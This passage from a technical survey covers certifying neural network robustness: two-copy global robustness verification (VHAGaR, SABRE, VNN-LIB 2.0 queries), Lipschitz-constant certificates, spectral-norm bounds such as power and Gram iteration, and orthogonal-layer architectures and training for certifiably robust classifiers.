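The solver then searches for a pair of inputs at which the two copies' scores for some class differ by at least δ. One query per class is enough, because swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of the difference. To check the margin-based property instead, we require the first copy to output label c with a margin of at least τ, and the second copy to give another class a score at least as high as c's.

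Global queries are much harder than local ones for two reasons. First, the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, so an ACAS Xu query goes from 300 to 600 ReLUs and the worst-case number of combinations of ReLU phases from 2^300 to 2^600. Second, the input region is larger, and bound tightening settles few ReLUs over the whole domain, whereas inside a small ball it settles many without a split. In the running network, both ReLUs are stable for inputs between 0.6 and 1.4, but all four ReLUs in the two copies are unstable for inputs from −1 to 1.

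In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. As a compromise for the time being, they recommended checking that the scores change by no more than a set limit around one fixed input, which requires only one copy of the network. They tested this on an ACAS Xu network at five points, with an input distance of 0.018. With a limit of 0.03 on the change in any score, all five points were robust. Four of the proofs took between 7 and 16 minutes, and the fifth took 10.6 hours, or 2.5 hours on five machines.

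They also suggested dividing the input domain into parts and checking each on a separate machine. The two inputs in a pair can lie in different parts, so to cover every pair, each query should confine only one input to its part and let the other lie outside it.

### Finding the smallest threshold with VHAGaR

VHAGaR treats the two-copy problem as optimisation. The goal is to find the smallest τ such that *all* inputs with a margin of at least τ keep their label, but a solver cannot check infinitely many inputs one by one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the largest margin at which *some* input can still lose its label. The smallest safe threshold lies just above that margin. For outer in the running classifier, the solver maximises |x| − 0.5 subject to |x − x'| ≤ 0.1 and |x'| ≤ 0.5. The maximum is 0.1, at x = 0.6 and x' = 0.5.

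The encoding is a mixed-integer program, like the one that Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi. A variable a is again 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, but each node's own bounds ℓ and u replace the very large constant M. For an unstable ReLU with input b and output f, the constraints are:

- f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b
- f ≤ u·a
- f ≤ b − ℓ(1 − a)

If a = 1, the constraints force f = b, and if a = 0, they force f = 0. Each unstable ReLU needs one such variable in each copy, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

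VHAGaR reduces this number by finding dependencies between the copies. Suppose the shift in the running example can only go upwards, so that x' ≥ x. The first node's input is x, so if that node is active in the first copy, it must also be active in the second. The second node's input is −x, so if that node is active in the second copy, it must also be active in the first. These two dependencies leave 9 of the 16 combinations of ReLU states. If a node has the same value in both copies, the copies can share one 0–1 variable for that node.

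Some dependencies follow directly from the perturbation and carry through later layers according to the signs of the weights. VHAGaR finds others by comparing the ranges of the same node in the two copies, or by solving a smaller optimisation problem for that node. An l_inf perturbation can move each pixel up or down, so it does not fix an order between the pixel's values in the two copies. Other perturbations, such as blacking out a square, leave most pixels unchanged, which gives VHAGaR far more dependencies to use.

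VHAGaR also runs an attack that varies both the input and its perturbation to find an input with a large margin whose classification the perturbation still changes. The result gives the solver, Gurobi, an initial lower bound. Gurobi then raises the lower bound and reduces the upper bound until they meet or time runs out. An unfinished run is still useful because the true threshold lies between the two bounds.

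Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, with a three-hour limit on the solver. The table shows the l_inf results, averaged over pairs of original and target classes. The threshold is a percentage of the largest margin any possible input can reach, and the last column gives the largest margin in the dataset on the same scale.

| Network | Neurons | Radius | Threshold | Minutes | Largest margin in dataset |
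|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| | | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| Digits, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| | | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 | 30% |
| Digits, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 | 46% |

The number of neurons does not reliably predict how long the check takes. Checking the network with 2,077 neurons took five minutes, while the check on one with 550 timed out at the same radius.

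The last column shows how useful the guarantee is in practice. At radius 0.1, the average threshold is higher than the largest margin in the dataset for both networks tested, so the guarantee typically covers no real images. Those images may still be robust, since the inputs that set the threshold can be noise. At radius 0.05, the guarantee covers the highest-margin images for two of the networks, but the bounds for the other two are too far apart to tell whether it covers any images.

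Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran Marabou with a binary search over the threshold, but it proved nothing useful on these six problems because its upper bounds were all above 100%, a margin no input can reach. Sampling was fast but misleading. On the largest network, a search around 70,000 dataset images found label changes only up to a margin of 12%, less than half the true threshold.

Across six tests, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the plain two-copy encoding but only 1.7 times faster than the encoding with dependencies and no attack, so the dependencies account for most of the speedup. None of the tests used an l_inf perturbation, and the speedup may be smaller for perturbations of that kind.

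### Branching on the difference between the copies

The triangle relaxation gave a bound of 1 on the difference between two copies of the running network with the same input, although the true difference is 0. For linked copies with input shifts of up to 0.1, the true maximum difference is 0.1, but a solver that relaxes each copy separately still cannot prove any bound below 1.

A better method tracks how far each node's value can differ between the copies. If the inputs to a ReLU differ by d, and d lies between −r and r, its outputs differ by at least (d − r)/2 and at most (d + r)/2. In the running network r is 0.1, and the inputs to the two nodes differ by d and −d. The outputs of the whole network therefore differ by at most

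(d + 0.1)/2 + (−d + 0.1)/2 = 0.1

which is exact, because d cancels.

These bounds can still be too loose on larger networks. Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE, which applies branch and bound to the differences. An ordinary split makes one ReLU active or inactive in one copy, while SABRE splits a node's difference d into the cases d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0. It uses a quick estimate to choose the node whose split should tighten the final bound most. In their small example, an ordinary split narrows the bounds on the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], while a split on the difference narrows them to [−0.067, 0.15].

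SABRE is sound but not complete, because some error can remain even after it has split every node on the sign of d. For example, if d = 0.1, the outputs of a ReLU may differ by 0.1 (both copies active), by 0 (both inactive) or by an amount in between. SABRE checks each possible counterexample by running the network on both inputs.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 queries that limit the change in one output. They first ran RaVeN, an existing tool that doesn't use splitting, on each query. The last two columns show how many additional queries each kind of split solved. For ordinary splits, the count uses the better of two methods.

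| Benchmark | Neurons | Time limit (seconds) | Queries | RaVeN | SABRE | Ordinary splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 420 | 230 | 42 | +67 | +12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 600 | 156 | 31 | +54 | +27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 600 | 156 | 23 | +27 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 1,800–7,200 | 158 | 10 | +23 | +31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 1,800–7,200 | 117 | 9 | +33 | +24 |

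RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the queries, or 39%. Ordinary splits did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10 because of the queries with the smallest shifts. With shifts of up to 1/256, ordinary splits solved 16 queries and SABRE solved 5, but with shifts of up to 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and ordinary splits solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting a difference helps less when the difference is already small, particularly in a network with many unstable ReLUs.

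These networks are larger than VHAGaR's, but most of the properties are much less global. For images, both inputs must lie in an l_inf ball of radius at most 12/256 around one given image and differ from each other by at most 3/256, whereas VHAGaR's queries cover every possible image. Only the ACAS Xu queries cover anything close to the network's operating range. They take their input ranges from the original benchmark and allow a distance of 0.1 between the two inputs.

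### Writing a two-copy query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Before version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to merge the two copies of the network into one network file. This prevented solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and it meant that the verified file was not the deployed one. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally.

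A query can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks a declaration as another copy of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. Roy and colleagues name global robustness as one use of `equal-to`.

Apart from its version line, the following query checks whether any input that the running classifier labels outer with a margin of at least 0.2 can lose that label after a shift of at most 0.1. Output 0 is the score for outer and output 1 the score for inner.

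```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] A[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- A[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (>= (- Y[0] Y[1]) 0.2))
(assert (<= B[0] B[1]))
```

The answer is UNSAT. If we lower the required margin from 0.2 to 0.1, it becomes SAT, with X = 0.6 and A = 0.5 as a counterexample.

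## Computing a certificate from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can differ between any two inputs at a given distance. VHAGaR and SABRE have to search for the worst pair, but Lipschitz certification needs only an upper bound on the constant. Once we have that bound, certifying a new input takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division.

### From a margin to a radius

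Suppose the scores form a vector with l_2 Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by a distance r, the score vector moves by at most L·r. The gap between the label's score and a competitor's closes fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount a. The score vector then moves by √2·a, while the gap shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. A movement of length L·r can therefore close the gap by at most √2·L·r, and the label cannot change as long as

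r < margin/(√2·L)

Brau and colleagues state this result with ≤ instead of <. The strict inequality is the safe choice because the two scores can tie at exactly that distance.

Other norms change only the factor √2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the factor is 2^(1−1/p) when the l_p norm is used for both the inputs and the scores. The factor is therefore 1 for the l_1 norm and 2 for the l_inf norm, where each score can change by the full L·r independently of the others.

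The classifier in the running example has the scores |x| and 0.5, so L is 1 and the margin at x = 1 is 0.5. The formula gives a radius of 0.35, although the boundary is 0.5 away. The radius is smaller than this distance because the formula allows for a rise in the inner score, which is constant.

A separate constant for each pair of classes avoids this loss. Let K_yj be a bound on how fast the difference between the scores of the label y and another class j can change. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all j, of

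(score of y − score of j)/K_yj

For the running classifier, the only score difference is F(x) = |x| − 0.5, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and the radius is exactly 0.5. With more classes, the class with the second-highest score does not always determine the radius. Suppose the scores are 4.1, 3.6 and −2, and the Lipschitz constants of the score differences are 1 for the second class and 20 for the third. The second class allows a radius of 0.5/1 = 0.5, but the third allows only 6.1/20 = 0.305.

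### Bounding the constant layer by layer

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. If one layer increases distances by a factor of at most a, and the next by at most b, the two together increase them by at most ab. The bias drops out when we subtract one output from another, and ReLU has constant 1. That leaves the weight matrices, whose l_2 constants are their spectral norms:

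L ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖Wn‖

Szegedy and colleagues used this product in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. We bound a pair constant K_yj by replacing the last matrix with the difference between its rows for y and j.

For a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights at every position, the norm must be the norm of the whole map from input to output. For example, a layer that adds each value to its neighbour has the weight vector (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41, but the layer almost doubles the norm of a long constant signal. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, we add their constants, so a residual block x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

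In the running network, W1 is the column (1, −1) and W2 is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so their product gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant, while the true constant is 1. At x = 1, the product bound therefore certifies a radius of 0.25, while the true constant would certify 0.5. The product bound cannot prove that the classifier is robust at radius 0.4 around this point, but Reluplex can, because the query is UNSAT.

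The product is too large because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. W2 increases lengths by √2 only when both hidden nodes change by the same amount in the same direction. But W1 always moves their inputs in opposite directions, and for any x at most one input passes through its ReLU. The error grows with depth. Feeding the network's output into a second copy still gives |x|, but the bound rises from 2 to 4. With ten copies, the bound is 1,024, while the true constant is still 1.

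### Computing a spectral norm from below and from above

Computing the exact spectral norm of a large matrix takes a long time, so most programs approximate it. If the approximation is too low, the certified radii will be too large.

Power iteration is the standard method for estimating the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector v of length 1 and uses the length of Wv as the estimate. It then multiplies Wv by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats with this as the new v. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the first two estimates are 1.58 and 1.96 if v starts with equal components.

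These estimates never exceed 2, because the spectral norm is the largest possible length of Wv. Stopping at 1.58 would make every radius 26% too large, and some certificates could be false. Luo and colleagues describe power iteration as giving an upper bound for each layer, which is true only once it has converged. Leino and colleagues run only a few rounds per training step, where a slight underestimate does no harm, but run the method to convergence before certifying anything.

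Convergence is hard to confirm from the estimates alone. If v started at (0.0001, 1), the first two estimates for diag(2, 1) would both be 1.000000 to six decimal places, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.00001 would return half the true norm. A random start this bad is unlikely.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts. The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, and the spectral norm of any matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. We can therefore replace W with WᵀW as often as we like, take the Frobenius norm of the result, and undo the squaring by taking roots. For diag(2, 1):

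| Squarings | Matrix | Frobenius norm | Bound on the spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(2, 1) | √5 | 2.24 |
| 1 | diag(4, 1) | √17 | 2.03 |
| 2 | diag(16, 1) | √257 | 2.001 |

Each squaring increases the lead of the largest singular value over the others, so the others soon contribute almost nothing. After k squarings, the bound for a matrix of rank m is too large by a factor of at most m^(1/2^(k+1)). For a 512 × 512 matrix, the bound is at most 0.3% too large after ten squarings. In exact arithmetic, the bound is valid whenever we stop, which makes Gram iteration the better choice for the final certificate. But the entries grow very fast, so a program has to rescale the matrix after each squaring and record the scaling.

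### Adding a score for "cannot certify"

Leino and colleagues build the comparison between margin and bound into the network as an extra output. Let y_i be the score of class i, let j be the predicted class, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. For a chosen radius ε, the score of the abstain class ⊥ is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i other than j

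This is the score that the strongest competing class would need to reach if its score rose, and the label's score fell, as fast as the bounds allow. The extended network outputs ⊥ unless y_j is greater than y_⊥.

In the running classifier, the inner score is constant, so its K is 0. At x = 1 with ε = 0.4, the outer score's true constant of 1 gives y_⊥ = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is below the outer score of 1, so the network outputs outer. The product bound of 2 gives y_⊥ = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is above 1, so the network outputs ⊥. If an input receives ⊥, the user can still check it with a complete verifier.

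Their Theorem 1 states that if the extended network gives any answer other than ⊥, the original network gives the same answer and is ε-locally robust at that input. Since y_⊥ is at least as high as the score of every other class, only the predicted class j can exceed it. If j does, then y_j > y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε for every other class i. For any x' within distance ε of the input, the score of i is at most y_i + K_i·ε and the score of j is at least y_j − K_j·ε, so j still scores higher and the label is unchanged. The same proof works with a pair constant in place of K_i + K_j, which lowers y_⊥ and leads to fewer abstentions.

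Theorem 2 uses this local guarantee to show that the network built for radius ε/2 meets the paper's definition of global robustness at radius ε. Suppose two inputs within distance ε of each other receive the labels c1 and c2, and neither is ⊥. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. By Theorem 1, the original network must label the midpoint both c1 and c2, so c1 = c2.

For the running classifier and ε = 0.1, building the network for radius 0.05 with the true constant gives the narrower of the two buffers discussed under global robustness, and building it for the full radius of 0.1 gives the wider one.

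### The case against global bounds

Like VHAGaR's threshold, a global constant depends on the worst place in the whole input space. If the scores change 100 times faster in some region of noise than around real images, even the exact global constant makes every radius 100 times smaller than the local slope would allow. The product bound adds further error. Weng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that the resulting radii were close to 0 on deep networks.

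They proposed bounding the local Lipschitz constant instead, the largest rate of change within a ball around the input. Their method, Fast-Lip, first computes a range for the input to each ReLU, as a verifier does. A ReLU that is active throughout the ball contributes a fixed amount to the slope, and one that is inactive throughout contributes nothing. For the unstable ReLUs, Fast-Lip adds up the positive and negative contributions separately, which gives upper and lower bounds on the slope for each input coordinate.

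When x is between 0.6 and 1.4, the running network's first ReLU is always active and its second is always inactive, so the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The margin of 0.5 would allow a radius of 0.5, but the constant is valid only within this interval, so the certified radius is 0.4. The product bound could not prove this robustness property.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues obtained radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values from Reluplex, and did so more than 10,000 times faster. But a local bound must be recomputed for every input. Leino and colleagues report that certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 5.8 seconds with a method that uses local bounds and 0.4 seconds with their own method, which uses a global bound.

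Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, make a different objection, using the same network for |x|. They show that in the l_inf norm, no ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound below 2, however many layers it has, so a better choice of weights could not improve on this network's bound of 2.

Huster and colleagues consider the slope of the output along a straight line through the input space. They add the sizes of all the changes in slope to the size of the slope at each end of the line, and prove that this total is at most 2k for a network with product bound k. The slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and has size 1 at each end. The total is 4, so a network that computes |x| must have k of at least 2.

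The gap widens for functions that bend more often. A zigzag that has ten corners and a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere else has a total of 10 × 2 + 2 = 22, so its product bound is at least 11, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. The function sin(x) also has constant 1, but it bends infinitely many times, so no finite product bound is large enough for networks to approximate it arbitrarily closely over the whole line. Penalising the product during training therefore discourages functions that bend often, even if they are never steep.

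Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the l_2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its l_inf norm. This is false for the running network's first layer, where the two norms are √2 and 1. But a direct argument gives the same limit for |x| and networks with one hidden layer. Each active hidden node adds the product of its input and output weights to the slope. These products must add up to 1 far to the right and to −1 far to the left, where a different set of nodes is active. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two layers' spectral norms is at least as large as this sum.

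### Why a global constant can be enough

A network with a small global constant remains possible despite both objections. Huster and colleagues themselves show that if inputs with different labels are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly and robustly at every distance below c/2. They found that 95% of the images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits are at an l_2 distance of at least 4.06 from the nearest image of a different digit. In principle, a global constant could therefore certify those images at a radius of about 2.

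Suppose that local Lipschitz constants certify a two-class classifier f at radius ε on every input in a finite set S. Theorem 3 of Leino and colleagues states that there is then another classifier g that gives each input in S the same label as f does and has a single global constant that certifies all of them at radius ε.

The construction of g starts from the fact that two inputs in S with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels. Now assign every point in the input space to the nearest member of S. This divides the space into cells, known as a Voronoi diagram. The walls between cells with different labels become the decision boundary of g, and the score is

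g(x) = ± (distance from x to the nearest such wall)/ε

with the sign given by the label of the nearest member of S.

Moving x by a distance r changes its distance to the boundary by at most r. If the move crosses the boundary, the two distances on either side together add up to at most r. The global constant of g is therefore at most 1/ε, and a move of length ε changes the score by at most 1. Every point on a wall is equally far from two members of S with different labels, so it is more than ε from both, and no other member is closer. Each member of S is thus more than ε from the boundary and has a score larger than 1 in size, which is enough to certify it. (The printed proof quotes the separation between differently labelled inputs as ε at this step. That would be too little, but the lemma it refers to does give more than 2ε.)

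For example, let S contain the points −1, 0 and 1, labeled outer, inner and outer. The decision boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5, and g(x) = (|x| − 0.5)/ε. This is the F from the running example, scaled differently.

The theorem covers only the inputs in S, and g gives every other input the label of its nearest neighbour in S, which may be wrong. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also does not show that training will find such a network, or that we could compute a tight bound for it. The product bound can be very loose. If S consists of twelve evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels, g is a zigzag with ten corners, and any ReLU network that computes it has an l_inf product bound at least 11 times the true constant.

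Whether the bounds are good enough in practice is therefore a matter for measurement. Leino and colleagues trained networks with the certificate in mind and compared the product bound with the steepest slopes that an optimiser could find:

| Dataset | Global constant, upper bound | Global constant, lower bound | Local constant, average lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
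| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On MNIST, the true constant is at least 83% of the product bound, so a better bound could improve the certificates only slightly. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the bound could be more than twice the true constant. On networks with ordinary training, the upper bounds were several orders of magnitude larger, which agrees with Weng and colleagues' findings. The objection holds for ordinary networks but much less for networks trained to have a small bound. Networks trained this way also use the MinMax activation, which sorts values in pairs, so the limit that Huster and colleagues proved for ReLU networks does not apply to them.

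Leino and colleagues found the product bound loose for l_inf certificates and restricted their work to the l_2 norm.

### How hard the exact constant is to compute

The exact constant of a ReLU network is its steepest slope over all the combinations of ReLU states that some input can produce. There may be exponentially many combinations, and Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing the constant is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues also cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis (2020) that the constant is hard even to approximate. That result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, so the result is no longer supported. Virmaux and Scaman's result does not depend on the hypothesis.

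Weng and colleagues prove a similar limit for certified radii. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an l_1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, where n is the number of neurons. A fast method may still come much closer on a particular network.

### Tighter bounds

The running network's product bound is too large because the two layers stretch different directions. SeqLip, also by Virmaux and Scaman, corrects for this. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it measures how closely the direction the first layer stretches most can line up with the direction the second stretches most, when the ReLU slopes are chosen to maximize the alignment. In the running network, the correction factor is 1/2, which lowers the bound from 2 to the exact value of 1. If these directions were random and independent, the factor for wide layers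 would approach 1/π per pair, but the directions are not independent in trained networks.

For networks with one hidden layer, Huster and colleagues discuss a "paired-layer" bound, which treats each ReLU as a switch and takes the steepest slope over all settings of the switches. In the running example, the slope is 1 with only the first switch on, −1 with only the second on, and 0 with both or neither on, so this bound is also exactly 1. Trying every setting takes exponential time, so in practice a program has to solve a looser version of the problem.

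LipSDP (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019) handles the whole network in one optimisation problem. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the input x of the running network changes by d, and the outputs of the two hidden nodes change by p and q. The inputs to the nodes change by d and −d. Since p has the same sign as d and is no larger in size, p(d − p) is never negative, and neither is q(−d − q). The output of the network changes by p + q, and multiplying out confirms that

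d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d, and the constant is at most 1.

LipSDP searches for such an identity automatically. It looks for the smallest t for which t times the squared input change, minus the squared output change, equals a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of the ReLU terms. The bound is then √t. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues. Solvers find the optimum reliably, but the matrix has a row for every input and hidden node, so it becomes very large for image classifiers. Most of its entries are zero because each layer interacts only with the next. Successors to LipSDP use this structure to replace the large condition with a series of smaller ones.

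Even LipSDP can be far from exact, because it uses the weights but not the biases. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slope 1 when x is above 1 or below −1, and slope 0 in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we change both biases from −1 to 1, both ReLUs are active for x between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. The two functions have the same weights, so any sound method that uses only the weights must return at least 2 for both.

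Methods that also use the biases can do better, but they have to restrict the inputs to a bounded region. Fast-Lip does this with ranges. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, encodes the slopes as a mixed-integer program and computes the exact constant over the region for the l_1 and l_inf norms, but only for small networks. The table compares the methods on the two functions, both of which have a true constant of 1:

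| Method | Running network | ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 2 |
| SeqLip or paired layers | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 |
| Fast-Lip, x from −3 to 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast-Lip, x from 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| LipMIP, x from −3 to 3 | 1 | 1 |

CLEVER, another method by Weng and colleagues, is fast enough for large networks but cannot produce certificates. It samples slopes at random points near the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest slope in the ball. As with power iteration stopped early, the estimate can be too low, which makes the radius too large.

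## Building and training a network that earns useful certificates

A tighter bound helps only if the network's true Lipschitz constant is small, and ordinary training does not limit it. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10. ResNet-56, an ordinary network with 56 layers, gives the image a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to 0 within an l_2 distance of about 0.07. The other network, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, gives the same image a margin of only 0.34 but has a certified radius of about 0.24.

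The ResNet's margin is 30 times larger, but it falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so no sound method could certify a radius above 0.07. The product bound would certify far less. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound of about 12 million. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than one millionth. The network's certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) was 0.0%.

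Shrinking the weights does not increase the certified radius, because the margin shrinks with the bound. In the running example, dividing each of the two weight matrices by its spectral norm, √2, lowers the product bound from 2 to 1 but also halves the output to |x|/2. If we also halve the inner score, the decision boundary stays where it was and the margin at x = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the certified radius is still 0.25. Larger certificates require layers that keep the bound tight and a training loss that produces large margins relative to that bound.

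### Keeping each layer's constant at 1

Most designs aim for orthogonal weight matrices. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1, and any product of orthogonal matrices also has norm 1. The product bound is therefore exact for the linear layers. Orthogonal layers also help training because gradients keep their size as they pass back through many of them.

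The least strict approach is a penalty. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, add a term to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this term alone, with suitable settings, replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) at each step. For the first layer of the running network, successive steps change the spectral norm from 1.41 to 0.71, 0.88, 0.98 and then 1.00. Training leaves time for only a few such steps after each update, and the next update moves the weights away again. The penalty needs little computation but makes the matrices only close to orthogonal, so a certificate must use the norms of the finished matrices rather than assume they equal 1.

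Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets include the product bound itself in the loss instead of setting a target for each layer, so training lowers the bound wherever this helps certify an input. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 6.9 seconds instead of 1.8, and training ran for 800 epochs instead of 115, for a total of about an hour and a half instead of three and a half minutes.

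Some penalties provide no certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a loss that penalises sampled pairs of nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than a chosen constant L allows. On all three datasets, a heavier penalty reduced the share of sampled pairs that exceeded this limit, but other pairs may still exceed it. L is therefore not a valid Lipschitz bound, and the paper reports only empirical robustness.

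A parameterization is stricter, because it builds an orthogonal matrix from parameters that training can change freely. The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ

The layer uses Q as its weight matrix. Since Aᵀ = −A, Q is orthogonal for any θ. For example, if A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), Q has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a rotation by 90 degrees. Larger entries in A give larger angles, but the angle never reaches 180 degrees. More generally, as Luo and colleagues point out, the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

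Keeping the layers exactly orthogonal requires a matrix inversion for each layer at every training step. After training, a program can compute the orthogonal matrix Q once and store it. Convolutional layers need more work. The program first applies a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and then makes each matrix orthogonal. The finished network still needs the Fourier transforms to make predictions.

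In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation with a different formula, I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have few columns, so the matrix to invert, VᵀV, can be small, but a single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. Their network, BRONet, uses these layers.

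Lai and colleagues also compared seven kinds of layer in similar networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. Certified robust accuracy at l_2 radius 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The BRONet layer scored highest, and layers with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 78.1%. On this evidence, computing requirements and numerical stability matter more than small differences in accuracy when choosing a layer.

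An optimizer can also keep W itself orthogonal throughout training. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and α is the step size, the update is

W_new = W · exp(−α(WᵀG − GᵀW)/2)

where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is the matrix exponential. The transpose of the matrix in the exponent is its negative, and the exponential of any such matrix is a rotation. The update therefore multiplies W by a small rotation, and W stays orthogonal. This approach is sometimes called manifold optimization, because the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices.

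Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long for a large network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only the first few terms of the series when the update is small, as it usually is in large networks. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The shortened series introduces small errors, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

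Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolutions, and LipNeXt doesn't use convolutions. It shifts some of the values stored at each image position by one position horizontally or vertically, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the values at each position. This gives up little if convolutions must preserve all distances exactly, because Hu and colleagues prove that the only such convolutions on a single grid of values that wraps around at the edges are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

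### Making networks deeper

Many modern image networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). The bound on such a block's Lipschitz constant, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, is often loose. For example, if g(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. The error multiplies with each additional block.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with an architecture called LiResNet. In each block, g is a single convolution with no activation, and the activation comes after the addition. The part of the block before the activation is then equivalent to one convolution, whose norm a program can estimate directly.

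The table shows certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l_2 radius 36/255 for networks of different depths, all trained with the same loss.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Only LiResNet improved with depth, and the gain from tripling its depth was about one percentage point.

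### Choosing the loss

Classifier training usually minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Softmax computes the class probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, which does not make it more robust.

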